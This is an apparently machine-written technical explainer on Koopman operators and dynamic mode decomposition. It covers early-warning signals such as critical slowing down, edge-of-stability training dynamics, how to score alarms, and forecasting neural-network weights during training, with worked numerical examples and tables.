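# Koopman methods for forecasting the behaviour of AI training runs and agents

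## Koopman operators and how to estimate them from data

A Koopman operator is a linear operator that describes how measurements of a dynamical system change from one time step to the next, even when the system itself is nonlinear. The mathematician Bernard Koopman introduced it in 1931 for problems in classical mechanics, and since 2008 engineers have had a simple way to estimate one from recorded data without knowing the system's equations. Researchers in fluid mechanics were the first to use the method, and others have since applied it to neural networks in training, agents acting in simulated environments, and language models called repeatedly on their own output. The method is attractive because linear systems are easy to forecast. If a linear model fitted to the first part of a training run, or to an agent's behaviour under test, also described what came next, it could warn of an instability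 or a sudden change of behaviour before anyone deployed the system.

### States, rules and observables

A dynamical system consists of a state x and a rule F that gives the next state, F(x). The state after that is F(F(x)), and so on. The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. Otherwise, the same x can have two different successors, and no single rule F can give the next state from x.

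Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, fits this description. The state is the list θ of all the network's weights, and the rule is F(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ). Here L is the loss (the network's error on its training data), ∇L is its slope with respect to every weight, and the learning rate η sets how far each weight moves downhill. Real training runs need a larger state. It includes the running averages of past gradients that most optimizers keep, and the step number if the learning rate follows a schedule. Each step also uses a random batch of examples, so the next state is partly random. *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, defines the operator for random systems using the expected value of a measurement one step later.

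An agent is a complete system only when combined with its environment. Let s be the state of the environment, and let the policy π be the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The agent observes o(s) and takes the action π(o(s)), and the environment moves to a new state that depends on s and that action. This rule for moving from one state to the next describes the closed loop, in which the agent and environment form one system and respond to each other. If the agent has a memory, the state also includes the memory's contents.

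People record observables of a large system instead of recording its whole state at every step. An observable is any number computed from the state, such as a single weight, the training loss, the distance of a robot's hand from its target, or the log-probability that a language model assigns to a given answer.

### The operator and its eigenvalues

The Koopman operator K turns an observable g into the same observable measured one step later:

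(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

Its linearity takes one line to prove. For any observables g and h and any numbers α and β,

K(αg + βh)(x) = αg(F(x)) + βh(F(x)) = α(Kg)(x) + β(Kh)(x).

The argument holds however nonlinear F is, because F appears only inside g and h. The drawback is that K acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions of the state, so in general no finite matrix represents it. *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Brunton, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) uses the phrase "no free lunch" for this exchange of a finite-dimensional nonlinear problem for an infinite-dimensional linear one.

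The exchange is worthwhile because some observables behave very simply. An eigenfunction φ is an observable that the operator merely multiplies by a number λ, called a Koopman eigenvalue, so Kφ = λφ. After t steps, its value is λ^t times its starting value, wherever the system started. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.9 halves its eigenfunction about every 6.6 steps. An eigenvalue may be a complex number, whose size gives the growth or decay per step and whose angle gives the rotation per step, so complex eigenvalues describe oscillations. An eigenfunction decays if its eigenvalue is inside the unit circle, the set of complex numbers of size 1, and grows if it is outside. The product of two eigenfunctions with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ is also an eigenfunction, with eigenvalue λ₁λ₂.

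Now take a vector g of ordinary measurements and suppose that each is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions. Then

g(x_t) = Σ λ_j^t φ_j(x₀) v_j,

where the sum runs over the eigenfunctions. The vector v_j, called a Koopman mode, lists how strongly the j-th eigenfunction shows up in each measurement. With the eigenvalues, eigenfunctions and modes in hand, a forecast a thousand steps ahead takes no more work than a forecast of one step. The sum can be infinite, however, and for chaotic systems it needs an extra term that no list of separate eigenvalues supplies.

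### An example with an exact answer

Brunton and colleagues study a family of two-variable systems for which a finite matrix does suffice. One member of it is

x′ = 0.9x  
y′ = 0.5y + 0.31x²

where the prime marks the value one step later. The x² makes the rule nonlinear. Suppose, though, that one treats x² as a third observable in its own right. Its next value is (0.9x)² = 0.81x², so each of the three observables has a next value that is a weighted sum of the three present ones. The weights form a 3-by-3 matrix:

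| | x now | y now | x² now |
|---|---|---|---|
| next x | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| next y | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| next x² | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

All entries below the diagonal are zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The eigenfunction for 0.9 is x. By the product rule, x² is the eigenfunction for 0.81, since 0.81 = 0.9². The eigenfunction for 0.5 is y − x², because 0.5y + 0.31x² − 0.81x² = 0.5(y − x²). It measures how far the state lies above or below the parabola y = x², and that distance halves at every step. A state therefore moves quickly towards the parabola and then slowly along it towards the resting point at the origin.

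If the system starts at (1, 2), the three eigenfunctions x, x² and y − x² all equal 1. After ten steps they equal 0.9¹⁰ = 0.34868, 0.81¹⁰ = 0.12158 and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098. The first is x, and the other two add up to y, so x ≈ 0.349 and y ≈ 0.123. Applying the original rule ten times gives the same numbers.

The example works because the three observables form a closed set, meaning that applying K to any of them gives a weighted sum of the same three. Mathematicians call the set of all their weighted sums an invariant subspace. Adding y² to the list breaks closure, because its next value is 0.25y² + 0.31x²y + 0.0961x⁴, which includes the new terms x²y and x⁴. Adding those two terms closes the list again, but in most real systems there are always more terms to add.

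Suppose someone records x and y but not x². They follow the system from (1, 2) for ten steps and use least squares to find the 2-by-2 matrix that best predicts each pair from the one before. The fit gets x right, but for y it gives y′ ≈ 0.117x + 0.603y. The matrix has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.603, and the second corresponds to nothing in the system. It is a compromise between 0.81 and 0.5, because a 2-by-2 matrix has only two eigenvalues and one of them is already 0.9. The fit looks good, since none of the ten one-step predictions of y is off by more than 0.015. But it ties y to x, which is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, while the real y is eventually multiplied by about 0.81. The forecast of y is a fifth too high after ten steps and nine times too high after thirty.

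| Model | Eigenvalues | y after 1 step | y after 10 steps | y after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix on x, y and x² | 0.9, 0.81, 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.123 | 0.0018 |
| Least-squares fit on x and y | 0.9, 0.603 | 1.32 | 0.148 | 0.0168 |
| Linearization at the origin | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.000000002 |

*Comparing DMD and KDMD for Slow manifold dynamics*, a worked example for the Python library PyKoopman, shows the same failure in a continuous-time version of this system.

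The last row of the table shows the older way of making a nonlinear system linear, which is to take the slopes of F at a resting point and drop everything else. At the origin x² has slope zero, so the term 0.31x² vanishes and y′ = 0.5y remains. That is accurate very near the origin and badly wrong at (1, 2). The Koopman matrix is exact over the whole plane. A fit on x and y falls in between, since it averages over the states that the system visited instead of relying on the slopes at one of them. Brunton and colleagues compared the three-observable model with the linearization in a related control problem, in which the second variable was unstable and an input could steer it. The penalty the controllers were designed to minimize was about a third as large for the one based on the three-observable model. Their example has a single resting state, and they show that an exact finite model containing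 the state variables is impossible for systems with several.

### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the same kind of fit for any number of measurements: a least-squares fit of one matrix that maps each snapshot of data to the next. Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013), in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, set it out as follows. Begin with snapshots z₀, z₁, …, z_m, each a column of n numbers. Put z₀ to z_{m−1} side by side in a matrix X, and z₁ to z_m side by side in a matrix Y, so that every column of Y is the successor of the column in the same place in X. Then compute

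A = YX⁺,

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a stand-in for the inverse that exists for every matrix. This choice of A makes the total squared error of AX − Y as small as it can be. The eigenvalues of A are the DMD eigenvalues, which serve as estimates of Koopman eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors are the DMD modes. To forecast, write the latest snapshot as a weighted sum of modes, multiply each weight by its eigenvalue once for every step ahead, and add the modes up again.

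For a network with a million weights, A would have a trillion entries, so the algorithm never builds it. The algorithm first computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣV*, which finds the r independent directions in which the snapshots vary and ranks them by how much of the data each accounts for. The matrix Ã = U*YVΣ⁻¹ describes the motion within those directions. It is r by r, so at most a hundred by a hundred for a hundred pairs of snapshots, and it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as A. An eigenvector w of Ã with eigenvalue λ gives the full-size mode (1/λ)YVΣ⁻¹w. Analysts often keep fewer than r directions because they expect the weakest ones to hold mostly noise. The eigenvalues depend on how many directions they keep, which is a matter of judgement.

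The residual is the part of the data that the fitted linear model fails to reproduce. It is Y − AX on the snapshots used for the fit, and the difference between forecast and measurement on later ones. These two residuals can differ greatly. Tu and colleagues prove that AX equals Y exactly whenever the columns of X are linearly independent, "even if the data are generated by nonlinear dynamics". A hundred snapshots of a million weights will almost always be linearly independent, so a residual of zero on the fitted part of a training run results from having far more weights than snapshots. Only snapshots that the fit did not use can test the model.

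X and Y can be built from any pairs of a state and its successor, even from different runs, and pooling runs can help. In measurements of the swirling wake behind a blunt body, Tu and colleagues found frequencies of 87.75, 172.6 and 261.2 hertz from one experimental run. When they pooled five runs, the peaks were sharper and closer to exact multiples of the lowest frequency, and a fourth peak, previously hidden by noise, appeared at 351.8 hertz.

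### Choosing what to measure

Plain DMD can only combine the numbers in the snapshots, which is why the fit on x and y failed. *A concise introduction to Koopman operator theory* (2024) attributes this weakness to DMD approximating eigenfunctions only to first order, which makes it valid only locally. Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley proposed extended DMD in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (2014). The analyst chooses a dictionary of observables, evaluates all of them on every snapshot, and runs the least-squares fit on the results. If the dictionary holds only the raw measurements, the method reduces to DMD. With the dictionary x, y and x², four successive states from (1, 2) are enough to recover the exact matrix above. The data must still contain the motion in question. If the run had started on the parabola, y and x² would have been equal throughout, and no method could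 have found the eigenvalue 0.5.

A dictionary is rarely closed in the way that x, y and x² are. Williams and colleagues therefore write the next value of any combination of dictionary observables as another such combination plus a residual, and choose the matrix that minimises the squared residuals on the data. As the data grow, the fit converges to the projection of the Koopman operator onto the dictionary, as *Beyond Invariant Dictionary* (2026) also states. This projection is the best approximation the dictionary allows, on average over the states sampled, so more data cannot remove the error caused by a poor dictionary.

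A bigger dictionary is not always better, either. Mezić and colleagues consider a system similar to the example above, with x₁′ = 0.9x₁ and x₂′ = 0.4(sin x₂ + x₁²) + 0.01x₂², and compute the largest relative error that the projection can make in one step for any combination of the dictionary's observables. The error is zero for the dictionary 1, x₁, x₁², but that model cannot predict x₂. Adding x₂ raises the error to 4.8 percent. Adding x₂² as well raises it to 82.3 percent, because the next value of x₂² depends on many functions that are not in the dictionary.

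Their second test shows that low one-step error does not guarantee good long-range forecasts. They fitted three models, each with a different dictionary, to 25 pairs of states of the Duffing oscillator, a textbook model of a particle moving between two wells. The model that used polynomials up to degree four had the lowest average one-step error but gave poor long-range forecasts. This is partly because a model with an imperfect dictionary becomes inconsistent as it runs, so its forecast of x² is no longer the square of its forecast of x. A common fix is to stop every few steps, keep only the predicted state and recompute the dictionary functions from it, as Mezić and colleagues did every four steps. The resulting forecast is no longer purely linear, so powers of the fitted eigenvalues no longer describe it.

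The dictionary can also be learned from the data. *Extended dynamic mode decomposition with dictionary learning* (2017) describes a procedure that trains a neural network together with the least-squares fit and uses the network's outputs as the observables.

Sometimes there is only one measurement, such as a logged training loss, and nothing else from which to build a dictionary. Past values can then take the place of the missing observables. Delay embedding means stacking several successive measurements into one vector before fitting, and DMD on such vectors goes by the name Hankel-DMD. The worked example again shows why it can succeed. If only y is on record, a fit from y to the next y has a single eigenvalue and must fail. But y is a sum of a part that shrinks by 0.81 per step and a part that shrinks by 0.5, and every sum of that kind satisfies

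y_{t+2} = 1.31y_{t+1} − 0.405y_t.

A linear fit on the pair (y_t, y_{t+1}) finds this relation and both eigenvalues without measurements of x. The eigenvalue 0.9 does not appear because x influences y only through its square. Tu and colleagues recommend the same technique for standing waves. All snapshots of a standing wave are multiples of one pattern, so plain DMD finds only one real eigenvalue, but an oscillation needs a complex pair.

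### Systems with inputs

So far the system has run by itself. Often something outside it intervenes: an engineer changes the learning rate, or an agent pushes on its environment. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, warn that plain DMD then gives wrong information about the system's own dynamics, since it attributes to the system what the input did. One of their motivating cases is an epidemic during a vaccination campaign, where infections may fall because of the vaccine and not because the disease is dying out. Their method keeps a record of the inputs u alongside the states and fits

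z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t,

finding A and B together. In practice one stacks the inputs under the states in X and computes the same pseudoinverse as before. A then estimates how the system moves when left alone, and B how it responds to inputs.

Whether to separate the agent's effect from the environment's depends on the question. Suppose the environment follows z′ = 1.1z + u, so that z grows by 10% per step when u = 0, and the agent's policy is u = −0.3z. Together they follow z′ = 0.8z, and z decays to zero. DMD on z alone finds 0.8, which is correct for this agent in this environment but can't be used to predict what the environment would do under another policy. DMD with control fits z′ = Az + Bu, but it can't recover A and B from these data. Because u is always exactly −0.3z, every pair with A − 0.3B = 0.8 fits equally well. To separate the two effects, the data must include actions that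 are not determined by the state, such as random exploration.

### From mechanics to machine learning

Koopman's 1931 paper covered Hamiltonian systems, the frictionless systems of classical mechanics, and he extended the theory with John von Neumann in 1932. According to *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021), this work was central to the proofs of the ergodic theorem, which relates averages over time to averages over states. Igor Mezić introduced the expansion in modes in 2005, and he and his colleagues extended the theory to systems that lose energy and settle down, which are much closer to training runs than Hamiltonian systems are. Peter Schmid developed DMD separately, as a numerical tool for fluid flows, and it first appeared in 2008. Clarence Rowley and colleagues then showed that Schmid's algorithm approximates Mezić's expansion, which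 gave people a reason to trust a linear fit on nonlinear data. Extended DMD and DMD with control both date from 2014, and learned dictionaries brought neural networks into the method a few years later. Machine learning now uses Koopman models too, and the 2026 tutorial by Mezić and colleagues covers their use in image-generating diffusion models, neural network pruning and reinforcement learning.

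## How a linear model could warn of a coming change

A linear model fitted once gives a forecast. If an analyst repeatedly refits it to the latest stretch of data (a window), the successive fits also show how the system's dynamics are changing. A warning could be that the largest eigenvalue is moving gradually towards the unit circle, that the residual is rising, or that the spectrum (the whole set of eigenvalues) differs from one window to the next.

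Each signal depends on a different assumption. An eigenvalue nearing the unit circle is a warning only if the coming change is a loss of stability, in which the system's tendency to return to its resting state slowly weakens. Grokking, for instance, may not be such a change. A rising residual is a warning only if the old model described the system well and the data stop fitting it before the change, not merely during it. A shifting spectrum is a warning only if each window is short enough for the rule to stay nearly constant within it, but long enough for the shift to exceed the estimation error. Only the eigenvalue signal has a threshold that theory fixes in advance, a magnitude of 1.

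### Critical slowing down

The theory behind that threshold needs only one variable. Let x be the distance from a resting state, and let

x′ = φx + noise,

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 and the noise is an independent random push at every step, with variance σ². Here φ is a Koopman eigenvalue, since the expected next value of x is φ times the present one. A disturbance therefore shrinks as φ^t and halves in ln 0.5 / ln φ steps. The variance V of x follows from a balance. One step shrinks the old variance to φ²V and the noise adds σ², so in the long run V = φ²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

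| φ | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance of x, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.78 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

This ever slower recovery as φ approaches 1 is called critical slowing down. It appears in the variance and in the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and the next and equals φ for this process. Anyone can measure both without a Koopman model, so any more elaborate signal has to do better than these two.

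φ can rise because many systems depend on a parameter that drifts. At some critical value of the parameter the resting state may vanish or lose its stability, an event that mathematicians call a bifurcation. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a review of warnings for climate tipping points, spell out what the method then takes for granted. The system must pass slowly through a bifurcation. The noise must be simple and weak. The data must be plentiful enough to estimate eigenvalues. And the system must already be near the critical point, with the parameter drifting steadily in one direction. If any of these conditions fails, the method can miss events or raise false alarms, and it is often unclear how to check them.

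Predicting when the change will come also requires knowing which type of bifurcation is approaching. If φ = e^(−α), then α is the rate of recovery per step. When the parameter drifts steadily, α² falls linearly to zero in a fold bifurcation, where a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. In a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to an oscillation, α itself falls linearly to zero. An analyst who extrapolates the wrong quantity will predict the wrong time. Du Plessis and colleagues add that extrapolation fails when the drift reverses or when a different eigenvalue overtakes the one being observed.

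### Estimating the eigenvalue from a record

Lag-one autocorrelation is a single real number, so it cannot represent a complex eigenvalue. In *Anticipating the occurrence and type of critical transitions*, Grziwotz, Chang and colleagues (2023) describe a method that can. They start from a delay embedding of one measurement. For each moment, they fit a linear rule to all the vectors in the window, giving most weight to those that resemble the current one, and take the rule's largest eigenvalue. They average these eigenvalues within the window and call the result the "dynamical eigenvalue". Hankel-DMD is closely related, but it fits one matrix to the window and weights every vector equally.

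The place where the eigenvalue meets the unit circle indicates the type of change. At +1 it is a fold. At −1 the system is about to start alternating between two values, and a complex pair points to a new oscillation. In three simulated models the estimate reached size 1 at the bifurcation and identified the type correctly. Grziwotz and colleagues also analysed five real records, and in the last window before the change they found these sizes:

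| Record | Size of the eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria under increasing light stress | 0.99 |
| Onset of voice in a physical experiment | 0.99 |
| Energy supply in plant tissue running out of oxygen | 1.01 |
| Sediments from the end of the last greenhouse climate | 0.91 |
| Power grid before a 1996 blackout | 0.99 |

The method has weaknesses that matter for neural networks. Noise pulls the estimate below 1, which may explain the 0.91. A single large disturbance can temporarily lift it above 1 even when no transition follows. In simulated ecosystems with many species, the estimates from some species' records never reached 1 before the change, and this happened more often as the number of species grew. Grziwotz and colleagues suggest checking how well the local fits predict the next state. In their simulations, the estimate was close to the true eigenvalue when the correlation between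 predictions and outcomes was above about 0.8. A larger problem is that all five records end in a known transition, so they can't be used to estimate how often a system that undergoes no transition would also score 0.99.

### Residuals and shifting spectra

Whether the residual rises depends on whether the analyst refits the model. Suppose φ climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 in the process above. If the analyst refits the model in every window, the one-step error has variance σ² both before and after the change, because the new fit uses the new φ. If the analyst keeps the old model, the error becomes 0.45x plus the noise, and its variance rises to 0.45² × 10.3σ² + σ², or about 3.1σ². The change therefore shows up in the old model's error, but refitting leaves only the error that no linear model of that form can remove.

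In *Generalized Stochastic Resilience for Early Warning Signals Based on Koopman Operator*, Miyauchi, Ikeda and Kawahara (2025) use a refitted model. They argue that the error of the fit should grow close to a bifurcation, because a list of separate eigenvalues describes the Koopman operator less and less well there. They also offer a proof that the error grows without limit. However, part of the proof takes the factor 1/(1 − φ²) from the variance of the state and applies it to the noise in a single step, which does not grow in the one-variable process, so their experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

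Those experiments used two simulated and three recorded datasets, each with cases that tipped and cases that did not. Miyauchi and colleagues compared the residual with variance, lag-one autocorrelation, the largest DMD eigenvalue and a neural network trained in advance on simulated transitions. Several signals separated the two groups in the simulated fold. On the three recorded datasets, the best signal differed each time and was never the largest DMD eigenvalue. It was lag-one autocorrelation for a system in which heat and sound drive each other, one version of the residual for ancient climate shifts, and the neural network for episodes of oxygen loss in the Mediterranean. Two versions of the residual, both with nonlinear dictionaries, did consistently well across all five datasets, and one of them still worked under measurement noise that made variance and autocorrelation unreliable.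 But the residual needs a lot of data, so Miyauchi and colleagues had to interpolate extra points in the climate and sediment records, which they acknowledge can create spurious correlations.

*Detecting regime transitions in time series using dynamic mode decomposition* (2019) proposed using DMD's reconstruction error to detect transitions. Detecting a transition is easier than warning of one, because a detector can respond while the change is under way.

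Sampling error makes shifts in the spectrum hard to detect. An estimate of φ from a window of n steps is typically off by about √((1 − φ²)/n). With 100 steps per window, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is about as large as the typical error in the difference between two windows, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 steps per window, the same rise is about three times the typical error. But longer windows give fewer estimates from which to see a trend, and if the rule changes quickly, each estimate averages over different versions of it. Estimating several eigenvalues at once takes even more data.

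### Changes that arrive without the signal

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) divide abrupt changes into three kinds, caused by a bifurcation, by noise, or by a parameter that changes too fast. Only the first kind involves critical slowing down.

Noise can carry a system out of a stable state. In the process above, let φ stay at 0.5 and suppose that the system behaves differently once x exceeds some limit. Random noise will eventually push x past that limit, even though the eigenvalue is still 0.5 and the dynamics have not deteriorated.

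A moving parameter can do the same without any noise. Ashwin and colleagues show this with a linear model whose matrix never changes. In a discrete version, the resting point c moves by r per step while x closes a fifth of its distance to c. The gap e = x − c becomes 0.8e − r at the next step and eventually settles at −5r. Suppose the system escapes once x lags more than 1 behind c. At r = 0.1, the lag levels off at 0.5 and the system keeps up indefinitely. At r = 0.3, the eigenvalue is still 0.8, but the lag heads for 1.5 and a system that starts with no lag escapes at the fifth step.

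Training is subject to many rapid outside influences, such as a sudden change in the learning rate or a switch to new data. Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that, for systems like this, a warning depends on knowing the future influences as well as the current state. Developers often know these influences in advance because they write the learning-rate schedule themselves, but a model fitted only to past weights or losses doesn't use that knowledge. In systems with several variables, the eigenvalues can also fail to warn of a change, because disturbances can grow for a while even when every eigenvalue is inside the unit circle.

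### Training at the edge of stability

Gradient descent has a stability border that we can compute exactly for a quadratic loss L = ½hθ², where the curvature h measures how quickly the slope changes. The slope is hθ, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the error θ by 1 − ηh. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/h. For h = 10, the border is at η = 0.2. At η = 0.19 the factor is −0.9, and 12% of the error remains after 20 steps. At η = 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and the error grows to 6.7 times its initial size after 20 steps.

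The factor leaves the unit circle at −1. As it approaches that value, the error changes sign at every step and its lag-one autocorrelation falls towards −1, so an alarm set to trigger when autocorrelation rises towards +1 will miss the instability. Infrequent logging can also hide it. A direction with factor −0.9 has a factor of about 0.00003 between snapshots taken a hundred steps apart, which looks like a disturbance that dies out at once. Eigenvalues near +1 are common and harmless. With η = 0.19, for example, a direction of curvature 0.01 has a factor of 0.998, so the weights just change slowly in that direction.

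A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and the largest is its sharpness. Sharpness above 2/η is a poor alarm for failure, because sound runs can also reach that level. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset at each step. Sharpness climbed until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value for the rest of training. In one run with η = 0.01, sharpness reached 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time. About 215 steps later the loss jumped. By the quadratic calculation the run should have diverged, but the loss soon began falling again. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate in a similar run, sharpness started to climb again and stopped at the new, higher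 value of 2/η. Learning rates low enough to keep sharpness from reaching 2/η made training unreasonably slow for standard networks on CIFAR-10, a common set of small images.

The swings keep the run from diverging, because they push the weights towards flatter regions. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes the path, with the swings averaged out, as ordinary descent plus a penalty on sharpness. According to *Edge Flow* (2026), the size of the swings lags behind the sharpness, so the sharpness overshoots the border and then oscillates around it. Once several directions have reached the border, the sharpness settles somewhat above 2/η. A linearization of a healthy run can therefore have eigenvalues slightly outside the unit circle for long periods.

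Developers usually compute each training step from a small random batch of data, and Cohen and colleagues note that sharpness then does not level off at a fixed value. But similar behaviour appears in language models trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The border then applies to a rescaled curvature and, with the usual momentum setting of 0.9 and no weight decay, is 38/η. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, trained GPT-style transformers at three learning rates and found that the rescaled sharpness stayed at the border for as long as the learning rate was constant. They also propose a substitute for sharpness, the smallest step along the next update that would raise the loss, which takes only five or six evaluations of the network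 to find. By this measure, curvature kept rising after the early phase of training in OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. The border was also rising, because the learning rate was falling, so the trend is consistent with curvature following the border but does not show that it was at the border.

An alarm that fires whenever an eigenvalue comes close to the unit circle would therefore fire in many healthy runs. How long a crossing lasts may be more informative. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, found that sustained crossings produce spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss, while brief ones produce ordinary oscillation. They trace the sustained crossings to Adam's running average of squared gradients. When gradients have been small for a while and start to grow, the average can keep shrinking, so Adam keeps enlarging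 its steps when they should get smaller. In their experiments, the curvature along the gradient predicted the start of a spike more accurately than the largest curvature in any direction.

### Measuring how good an alarm is

An alarm should predict failure within a fixed number of steps, because a prediction that a run will fail at some unspecified time can never turn out wrong. The true-positive rate is the share of runs failing within that horizon for which the alarm fires before the failure. The false-positive rate is the share of runs not failing within the horizon for which the alarm fires at all. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the failure.

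These rates should be calculated for whole runs. If an alarm has a 1% chance of firing wrongly in any one window, it would fire at least once in 63% of uneventful runs with 100 independent windows.

Most signals are scores, and the analyst picks the threshold that triggers the alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. AUROC summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every failing run scores higher than every sound one.

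None of these figures is the chance that a given alarm is right, which also depends on how common failures are. Take N runs, of which a fraction p will fail. The alarm fires in N × p × TPR failing runs and in N × (1 − p) × FPR sound ones, where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives

share of alarms that are right = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

For an alarm that catches 90% of failures and fires in 10% of sound runs, the result is:

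| Share of runs that fail | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The signal and its AUROC are the same in every row. The first row applies to researchers who test on equal numbers of failing and sound runs, and the rows near the bottom apply to a developer whose runs seldom fail. When 1% of runs fail, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 10% to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be right. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the collapse of honey bee colonies. Whether a low share of correct alarms is tolerable depends on what the alarm triggers. An alarm that is right one time in twelve may be worth having if it only triggers saving an extra copy of the weights, which costs little, but it probably doesn't justify halting an expensive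 run.

Testing a signal only on systems known to have changed leaves the false-positive rate unmeasured and also distorts the signal itself. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They held every parameter constant, so no bifurcation was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 populations still collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these populations before the collapse than in the otherwise identical ones that survived. A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a run of losses, and such a run raises the variance and autocorrelation measured in a moving window. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found rising variance in large chance excursions whether or not a transition followed.

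Studying only training runs that crashed could lead to the same mistake. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments to avoid it, and small training runs are far easier to replicate than lakes or ice ages. A researcher can train a hundred small networks from different random starting points, set the alarm threshold in advance, and count the alarms in every run, including those that did not crash.

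## Forecasting a network's weights during training

The first researchers to fit Koopman models to training runs wanted to save computing time, not to warn of failures. If a fitted linear rule can predict the weights a thousand steps ahead, a developer can set them to the predicted values and skip those steps. Three groups released papers on Koopman models of training in June 2020, and two of them tried this shortcut. Both fitted a model to one stretch of training and applied it to steps outside that stretch, so their results are also a first test of whether training can be forecast.

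### Replacing gradient steps with matrix products

Dogra and Redman (2020), in *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory*, treat the training algorithm as a rule T that turns the present weights w into the next ones. Like any such rule, T has a Koopman operator U. Take the observable I(w) = w, which simply returns the list of weights. Applying U to it gives

(UI)(w) = I(T(w)) = T(w).

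Anyone who knew how U acts on I could therefore advance the weights exactly as training does, without computing another gradient.

The argument is valid, but it holds for every rule T, and it doesn't show that a matrix acting on the weights can forecast them. Such a matrix works only if the next weights are weighted sums of the present ones, and in the earlier example x and y did not meet this condition without x². Dogra and Redman use the DMD formula to fit such a matrix to the raw weights. They justify this with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system near a resting point behaves like a linear one after a continuous change of coordinates, and they assume that late training takes place near such a point. The theorem only partly supports their method, because a fit on raw weights makes no change of coordinates, and because the theorem excludes resting points with neutral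 directions, whereas large networks usually have many directions in which the loss is flat.

One matrix for the whole network would also require too much computation. In a network with n layers of n nodes, which has about n³ weights, each forecast step would take about n⁶ operations. A gradient step on a batch of j examples takes about jn³. Dogra and Redman therefore group the weights by node. Each group contains one node's incoming weights and its bias, and has its own small matrix, which doesn't use the weights in other groups. A forecast step then takes about n⁴ operations, fewer than a gradient step when the batch has more than n examples.

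Dogra and Redman tried this on two small networks, with 25 random starting points for each optimizer. One network solves differential equations from mechanics and has 152 weights and biases. They trained it on the same batch at every step, so its training had no randomness. They recorded its weights from step 35,000 to step 45,000 of a 60,000-step run and forecast the remaining 15,000 steps. The other network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and has 16,750 weights and biases. They recorded its weights during epochs 3 to 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and forecast the next two epochs, or 1,876 steps. Each node in its first layer has 785 incoming weights and biases, so they split these into five groups of 157.

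Each forecast's score was the number of ordinary optimizer steps needed to reach the same loss, divided by the number of forecast steps. A score of 1 means that the forecast reached the same loss as an equal number of optimizer steps would have.

| Network and optimizer | Forecasts that lowered the loss | Median ratio | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solver, Adam | 84% | 0.85 | 98 |
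| Equation solver, Adagrad | 92% | 1.00 | 132 |
| Equation solver, Adadelta | 100% | 1.00 | 141 |
| Digit classifier, Adadelta | 100% | 0.97 | 15 |

The second column sets a low bar, and in four of the 25 Adam runs the forecast failed to lower the loss at all.

The speedup is the time the optimizer needed to reach the forecast's loss, divided by the time the forecast took. It covers only the forecast part of training. The optimizer still had to run the first 45,000 steps of the equation solver's training, so even if forecasting the last 15,000 took no time, the whole run would be only 1.33 times as fast. For the digit classifier, covering seven epochs in the time of slightly more than five makes the whole run about 1.36 times as fast. Dogra and Redman do not state whether their timings include fitting the matrices. They also used the same recording period for every run and leave open how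 to choose it for a new network.

### Two simpler forecasts

The simplest forecast is that the weights will stop changing. Its error for each weight is the amount by which that weight later changes. In the ten Adadelta-trained equation solvers with the smallest errors, Dogra and Redman found that the fitted matrices' forecast error was typically 0.44% of that amount, or over 200 times smaller than the error from assuming no change.

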